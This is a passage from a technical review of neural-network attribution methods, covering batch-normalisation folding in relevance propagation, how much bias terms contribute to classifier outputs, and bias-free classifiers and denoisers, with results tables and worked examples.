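Pahde and colleagues supplied several. They tested pretrained networks on 50 ImageNet classes, with up to 640 images per class. To measure faithfulness, they blurred image regions in order of relevance and averaged the drop in the output. They also measured the share of relevance inside the object's bounding box and how much the heatmap changed after small changes to the input. The table gives their results before and after canonization for a version of relevance propagation that follows only positive terms in the convolutional layers:

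| Network | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Relevance inside the box (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 |

DenseNet-121 benefited most. With Excitation Backprop, a closely related method, its faithfulness rose from 0.15 to 0.31 and the share of relevance inside the box from 0.53 to 0.73. However, its heatmaps for different classes became more alike. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to a stronger focus on the object, which would make the heatmaps similar for any class.

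The results for EfficientNet-B0 were mixed. With a rule that also counts negative terms, faithfulness fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and the share of relevance inside the box fell from 0.79 to 0.73. With Excitation Backprop, that share fell from 0.79 to 0.72. But on Pascal VOC, a dataset with more varied compositions, Excitation Backprop's share of relevance on the object rose from 0.26 to 0.37. The difference may arise because ImageNet objects are usually in the centre of the picture, so a heatmap can score well there just by highlighting the centre.

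For the Relation Network, Pahde and colleagues used artificial scenes in which they knew which objects mattered for each question. On complex questions, they measured the share of the most relevant pixels that lay on those objects. Canonization raised this share from 0.54 to 0.63 for relevance propagation but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.62 for Excitation Backprop.

In a search over 2,592 configurations for a VGG-13, half of them with canonization, canonization also had a large effect on which setting gave the most faithful heatmaps in the early layers. A rule tuned on the original network may therefore be a poor choice for the folded one. The case for folding is strong for DenseNets, but the gains in faithfulness for VGG-16 and ResNet-18 are at most 0.03 in these ImageNet tests, and the tables give no error bars.

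### Folding in current software

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents Zennit, a tool for relevance propagation and related methods. Pahde and colleagues used Zennit for their experiments, and Rao and colleagues used it for relevance propagation, with batch normalisation merged into adjacent layers.

In Zennit, folding is a separate step that the user chooses. *Functions to produce a canonical form of models fit for LRP* describes one tool that merges every batch normalisation directly after a linear layer, and another that merges pairs of layers the user names. The automatic tool cannot handle the DenseNet blocks that normalise the outputs of several earlier blocks together. *Writing Custom Canonizers* warns that these tools, like the propagation rules, change the attribution.

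The merge writes the folded values into the linear layer and turns the batch normalisation into an identity, so code that later adds up all the constants does not count any of them twice. The user can also undo the merge, which makes it easy to compute a heatmap with and without folding and see how much it changes.

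## How much biases matter, and networks trained without them

A network can have a large offset and still perform almost as well when trained without biases, so the size of the offset does not show whether the network needs them. Removing the biases makes gradient-times-input scores sum to the output, but it does not necessarily make heatmaps better at locating the important pixels.

### How large the offset is

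In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues split each logit of a trained classifier into J·x and the offset, and let each part choose a class by itself. A classifier has one offset per class, so the offset's choice is the class with the highest one. They also trained networks without biases for comparison. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly (Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing):

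| Dataset | Classes | Whole network | J·x only | Offset only | Trained without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 | 62.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 | 94.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the part of the output that gradient-times-input leaves out achieves 36.5% accuracy by itself, compared with about 1% for guessing. Wang and colleagues call the contribution of biases to correct predictions "non-negligible", but it seems larger than that word suggests.

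The biases are the same for every image, so the offset's accuracy comes from how the gates respond to each image. If only the output layer had biases, the offset would predict the same class every time and be right about 1% of the time.

The accuracies of J·x and the offset also depend on the data format. Shifting the pixel values moves part of each logit from one to the other, which could raise or lower either accuracy, but the whole network would still classify 66.8% of the CIFAR-100 images correctly.

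The networks trained without biases lost 4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and only 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. In these networks the whole logit is J·x, so they evidently learned to do most of what the offset did without having one. A large offset in a network with biases is therefore not evidence that the task requires it.

The biases above a hidden layer can also contribute more than the whole output. Grabska-Barwińska found this for many layers of ResNet-50 with the gazelle photograph, whose logit is 18.3. But the size of this contribution varies partly with how the network implements its function, so it does not measure how much the classifier depends on its biases.

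### Setting every bias to zero

Grabska-Barwińska set all the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers from Lucid, a software package for visualising neural networks. The classifiers that used batch normalisation mostly stopped working. The six that did not use it (AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of InceptionV1) hardly changed, and all but one lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exception was CaffeNet according to the paper's main text, but the version of InceptionV1 made with the Caffe software according to its supplement.

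Without their biases, these six networks produced logits close to the original logits multiplied by a constant below 1. This scaling keeps the classes in the same order but makes the network less certain. With two classes, for example, logits of 10 and 8 give the first class a probability of 88%, and multiplying both by 0.8 lowers it to 83%.

The batch-normalised networks might have been able to learn the task without biases, even though they failed when their biases were set to zero after training. Their effective biases include the running means, which centre the values in each channel. In the earlier example, a linear layer and its normalisation together compute 4x − 5. The running mean of 3 implies that x averages 1.5, so the output averages 1. Setting the effective bias to zero gives 4x, which averages 6. When every channel of every layer shifts like this, the later weights receive inputs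 very different from those they were trained on.

In another test, Grabska-Barwińska multiplied the pixel values by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. A ReLU network without biases would choose the same class at every factor. VGG-16, VGG-19 and one version of InceptionV1 remained accurate when the pixel values were up to 100 times larger than normal, which fits the finding that their biases hardly matter. AlexNet and CaffeNet were less robust, even though they too lose little accuracy without biases. Both contain local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity that depends on nearby channels. This can break positive homogeneity even when every bias is zero.

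### Removing biases gradually

A network that fails when its biases are suddenly removed may still be able to adapt to their absence. Grabska-Barwińska therefore gradually reduced the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 while retraining the other weights to reproduce the original network's outputs. In ResNet-50, the procedure shrank the running means and trainable shifts of the batch normalisation but left its scales and variances fixed.

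ResNet-50's biases reached zero in 200 steps, each with at least 200 batches of 64 images. That is about two passes through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, and some further training followed with the biases at zero. VGG-16 regained all of its original accuracy, and ResNet-50 regained more than 99% of it.

ResNet-50 therefore relied on its biases because of how it was trained, and could do nearly as well without them. The network retrained without biases gave the gazelle photograph a logit of 20.2, and the activation scores within each layer summed to exactly 20.2.

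### Do complete scores make better heatmaps?

The two versions of ResNet-50 made it possible to compare heatmaps with and without an offset. Grabska-Barwińska removed pixels from a photograph, starting with those that the heatmap ranked least important, until the network chose a different class. The measure was the share of the image signal removed by then,

e = 1 − ‖x_s‖/‖x‖,

where x is the original photograph, x_s is what remains of it and ‖·‖ is the Euclidean length. A good heatmap allows more to be removed, because it ranks the unimportant pixels correctly.

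Smooth heatmaps have an advantage in such tests, so Grabska-Barwińska repeated the test with heatmaps that the same method had produced for other photographs, and subtracted the result from the original one. If a photograph's own heatmap allowed the removal of 30% of the signal and the borrowed heatmaps allowed 20%, the method would score 10 points. When the test started with the most important pixels instead, the uncorrected results could not separate good methods from bad ones, because removing about 4% of the signal from a photograph changed VGG-16's decision whichever method had ranked the pixels.

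#### Activation maps and bias maps

In VGG-16, maps of activation scores outperformed maps of bias contributions in every layer. The sum of the activation maps from the top three layers outperformed FullGrad, and including more layers improved the result further. Adding the gradient-times-input map of the pixels made the result worse.

Grabska-Barwińska used a variant of FullGrad that sums the bias contributions within each layer before taking absolute values, whereas the published method of Srinivas and Fleuret processes each channel separately. The layer-by-layer comparison is therefore the more convincing result. It also makes sense, because activation times gradient measures a unit's share of the output more directly than its bias contribution does.

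Grabska-Barwińska concluded that FullGrad works well because it combines many layers, not because its underlying decomposition is exact. The rescaling step supports this conclusion, since it removes the size of each channel's bias from the published FullGrad map.

#### ResNet-50 with and without biases

The bias-free version of ResNet-50 produced better signed activation maps in most layers. With absolute values, the improvement was small or absent.

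The best maps came from the top two layers. They allowed about 10% more of the image to be removed than borrowed maps did, while the plain gradient allowed about 2% more. Removing the biases did not improve these maps or the absolute gradient-times-input maps of the pixels, and in VGG-16 it hardly changed the maps. Grabska-Barwińska concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

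The test can support only part of this conclusion, because it uses only the order of the pixels. Doubling every score in a heatmap would not change the result, even though scores that had summed to a logit of 20.2 would now sum to 40.4. The test therefore cannot measure whether the scores have the right sum. Taking absolute values before the test also usually changes the sum.

The top two layers are also a poor place to look for an effect. Few biases lie above them, so their activation scores were already missing little of the logit. The two versions of ResNet-50 produced very similar maps for these layers, while their maps for the first convolutional layer had a correlation of only about 0.3. The pixel maps are a fairer test because all of the biases lie above the input. Those maps did not improve, which is the best evidence for Grabska-Barwińska's view. But retraining changed the network's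 weights as well as its offset, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of completeness.

The experiments show that a heatmap can find the regions a classifier relies on without accounting for the whole logit. But the amount it leaves out matters to someone who wants to know why the logit is 18.3 instead of 10.

### Networks trained without biases

Instead of retraining an existing network to remove the offset, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers without biases from the start. They wanted to get the scores of integrated gradients with as little computation as gradient-times-input.

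#### Why the two methods agree

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients multiplies x_i by the average of ∂f/∂x_i over the points αx, where α runs from 0 to 1. A bias-free ReLU network is positively homogeneous, so f(αx) = α·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i gives

α · ∂f/∂x_i (αx) = α · ∂f/∂x_i (x).

Dividing by α shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The average gradient between zero and x is therefore the gradient at x, and the score becomes x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, which is gradient-times-input. The gradient may not exist at zero, but a single point does not affect the integral.

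Hesse and colleagues prove more generally that, for functions homogeneous of degree k ≥ 1, integrated gradients equals gradient-times-input divided by k. This is because the gradient at αx is α^(k−1) times the gradient at x, and the integral of α^(k−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k. For k = 2 this gives the half rule used in gated layers.

In a bias-free ReLU network, gradient-times-input has all the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The plateau problem also disappears, because without biases the output is zero wherever the gradient is zero.

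Hesse and colleagues compared gradient-times-input with Integrated Gradients on ImageNet. In networks with biases, the two methods' scores differed by an average of 79% for AlexNet, 98% for VGG-16 and 94% for a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation. Without biases, these differences were at most 1.2%, which the researchers attribute to the numerical approximation of the integral.

The 98% figure for VGG-16 is surprising, because Grabska-Barwińska set that network's biases to zero with little effect on its activation maps. But the two studies used separately trained networks and measured different things, and pixels with scores close to zero can inflate a relative difference. The figure shows that the two methods can disagree strongly in a network with biases, but it doesn't measure how much of the logit comes from the offset.

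#### The cost in accuracy

Hesse and colleagues measured how often the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes:

| Network | With biases (%) | Without biases (%) | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21 | 78.54 | 3% |
| VGG-16 | 90.44 | 90.25 | 2% |
| ResNet-50 version | 92.56 | 91.12 | 19% |

They call these losses marginal, which is fair for AlexNet and VGG-16. The ResNet-50 version, however, made almost a fifth more errors. They suspect that the networks make up for the missing biases by learning to average over a layer.

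#### The quality of the scores

To compare attribution methods on AlexNet, Hesse and colleagues blurred a growing share of the pixels in each image. They chose which pixels to keep or blur according to the scores, then measured either the logit of the correct class or the accuracy:

| AlexNet version and method | Gradients needed | Logit when keeping the highest scores (higher is better) | Logit when keeping the lowest scores (lower is better) | Accuracy when keeping the largest absolute scores (higher is better) | Accuracy when blurring the largest absolute scores (lower is better) |
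|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases, integrated gradients | 128 | 7.57 | 1.67 | 25.22 | 11.12 |
| Without biases, integrated gradients | 128 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Without biases, gradient-times-input | 1 | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Without biases, gradient alone | 1 | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
| Without biases, random scores | 0 | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

In the bias-free AlexNet, gradient-times-input does as well as integrated gradients and is faster, because it needs 1 gradient instead of 128. The table demonstrates this gain in speed, but not that removing the biases improved gradient-times-input, because Hesse and colleagues do not report that method for the ordinary AlexNet. Integrated gradients did slightly better on the ordinary network than on the bias-free one by all four measures, although comparisons between the two networks are uncertain because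 their logits and accuracies differ.

Speed matters most when attribution is part of training. Some researchers penalize high attribution scores for features the network should not use, which requires computing new scores at every training step. Hesse and colleagues tried such a penalty on health survey data from about 13,000 people, to predict who would be alive ten years later. They drew 200 training sets of 100 people each and used the penalty to favour predictions based on few features.

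The bias-free network with gradient-times-input outperformed every other method that needs only one gradient. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples its baselines, needed about 32 samples to match it and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, training with 32 samples took about 130 times as long as training with gradient-times-input.

### Bias-free denoisers

The benefit of removing biases is clearest in denoisers, networks that clean up noisy photographs. A denoiser outputs a whole image, so its local affine map has one offset per output pixel. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, call this list of offsets the net bias and measure its overall size at different noise levels.

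They first used DnCNN, a denoiser with 20 convolutional layers, on small patches of natural images. Noise levels are given as standard deviations, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. When they trained the network on noise levels from 0 to 100, the net bias stayed small and grew only slightly with the noise. With training only up to 55 or 30, the net bias was small within the training range but increased very rapidly beyond it, and the denoised images became far worse. Three other architectures behaved the same way.

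The size of a network's offset can thus depend strongly on whether the input resembles the training data. If classifiers behave similarly, gradient-times-input could leave out much more of the output for an unusual image than for a typical one. This would be worth measuring, because people often want explanations for unusual inputs.

#### Removing the net bias

A large net bias could be a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Mohan and colleagues tested this by retraining each architecture without any additive constants, including those in batch normalisation. The bias-free networks did as well as the originals within the training range and kept working far outside it. For example, both versions of DnCNN were trained on noise levels up to 10. At a level of 90, the ordinary version failed, while the bias-free one performed about as well as the best denoisers. Since the two versions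 differed only in their constants, this is good evidence that the biases caused the failure.

Positive homogeneity explains part of the result. Dividing an image with noise level 90 by 9 gives a faint image with noise level 10, which is within the training range. In a bias-free network, the output for the original image is 9 times the output for the faint one. But the faint image still has far more noise relative to its content than a typical training image, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings do not fully explain why the network can denoise it.

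In early experiments on images that were both noisy and blurred, the bias-free networks handled new noise levels as long as the amount of blur stayed the same, but they handled new amounts of blur no better than ordinary networks did.

Removing the net bias also makes these networks easier to explain. Each output pixel is exactly a weighted sum of the input pixels, and the weights are one row of the gradient matrix. In the examples Mohan and colleagues show, the weights sum to one, so the network computes a local average. The average covers a larger area when the image is noisier, and it avoids mixing pixels from opposite sides of an edge.

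#### A bias-free denoiser from 2026

Researchers still build networks without biases. Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, combines the idea with a more modern convolutional design. The network has about 0.82 million parameters and was trained on noise levels up to about 64. At a noise level of 200, about three times the training maximum, it raises image quality from 7.4 to 20.0 decibels, a logarithmic scale on which higher values mean a closer match to the clean image.

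On a standard set of colour photographs with a noise level of 50, Markou's bias-free network scores 28.10 decibels. DnCNN scores 27.95, and SCUNet, which has about 22 times as many parameters as Markou's network, scores 28.61. Markou treats the first two scores as equal because the difference is small. Markou did not train a version with biases, so the paired comparisons by Mohan and colleagues remain the better evidence that removing biases helps with unfamiliar noise.

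Several parts of a modern network have to change for its output to scale exactly with its input. Markou uses leaky ReLUs because the more common GELU is not positively homogeneous. The batch normalisation subtracts no mean and adds no shift. It divides by a stored standard deviation in evaluation mode but uses the current batch's variance during training, so the network scales exactly only in evaluation mode. When Markou multiplied the input by various factors, the output scaled by the same factor each time, with a relative error below 0.0001. A single layer normalisation raised the error to about 0.9.

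Markou first limits the pixel values of the noisy image to between 0 and 1, so the whole procedure does not scale exactly even with an exact network. Doubling a value of 0.8 would give 1.6, but the network would receive 1.

### Normalisation without biases

Layer normalisation causes this failure even if it adds no constant. It divides an input's activations by their standard deviation, so doubling the activations also doubles the standard deviation and leaves the result the same. As with batch normalisation in training mode, the gradient-times-input scores therefore sum to zero.

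A simpler normalisation, which divides x_1 by the length of the whole input, shows the effect:

g(x) = x_1/√(x_1² + x_2²).

At (3, 4), the length is 5 and the output is 0.6. The derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so the scores are 0.384 and −0.384. They sum to zero rather than 0.6, even though the function has no biases. If the backward pass treats the length as a constant, as in the RelP method described earlier, the scores become 0.6 and 0, which sum to the output.

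Llama 3.1, the language model on which Arora and colleagues tested RelP, has no biases in its gated layers, but it normalises its activations. Leaving out the biases is therefore not enough to make plain gradient-times-input scores complete in such a model.

### What a bias-free network cannot do

A ReLU network without biases always outputs zero when every input is zero. For a classifier, this means every class has a logit of zero and therefore the same probability. Hesse and colleagues list this as a limitation, and note that biases help a network fit its data for the same reason that an intercept helps a linear model.

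Positive homogeneity is even more restrictive because it applies at every input. Suppose a bias-free network has to detect fever from one number, a patient's temperature in degrees Celsius. For positive temperatures, each logit is a fixed number times the temperature, so the same class has the highest logit at 37 degrees and at 40, and the network classifies healthy and feverish patients the same way. Inputting the difference from 38 degrees instead would solve the problem, because the threshold would then be zero.

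The restriction can be useful for photographs. Hesse and colleagues multiplied normalised ImageNet images by factors below 1, which fades them towards a uniform colour. The ordinary AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply, while the bias-free AlexNet's did not change.

Contrast changes the softmax probabilities but not which class is chosen, so they are only partly right to state that it does not affect the softmax output. With two classes, logits of 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of 73%. Halving the contrast halves the logits, which lowers the probability to 62%, and doubling the contrast raises it to 88%. Raising a picture's contrast therefore makes a bias-free classifier more confident, even if the picture is no easier to recognise.

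#### Constants hidden in the inputs

A network without bias terms can still have the equivalent of biases if its inputs contain a constant. If one input always equals 1, its weights act as first-layer biases. One-hot encoding, which represents a category with one input per option, can have the same effect less obviously. For example, four inputs could stand for the blood types A, B, AB and O, with the patient's type set to 1 and the others to 0. Adding 5 to all four weights into a unit raises its pre-activation by 5 for every patient, as a bias of 5 would.

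The health survey data that Hesse and colleagues used is one-hot encoded, which may be why removing the biases barely changed accuracy. Without biases, the network's gradient-times-input scores sum to its output. But part of the score for a patient's blood type may be a constant that the network adds for every patient, so the complete scores can be more misleading than incomplete scores with a separate offset.

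#### Scores still jump at borders

Removing the biases does not make heatmaps stable. By Armenta's rule for border crossings, individual scores can still jump, although their sum no longer does.

The small bias-free network from the beginning, 2·ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + 3·ReLU(x_1 − x_2), has a border at x_1 = x_2. Near the point (1, 1), the scores are close to 2 and 2 on one side of the border and close to 5 and −1 on the other. Both pairs sum to the output of about 4, but an arbitrarily small change in the input can turn x_2 from an equal contributor into one that counts against the output.
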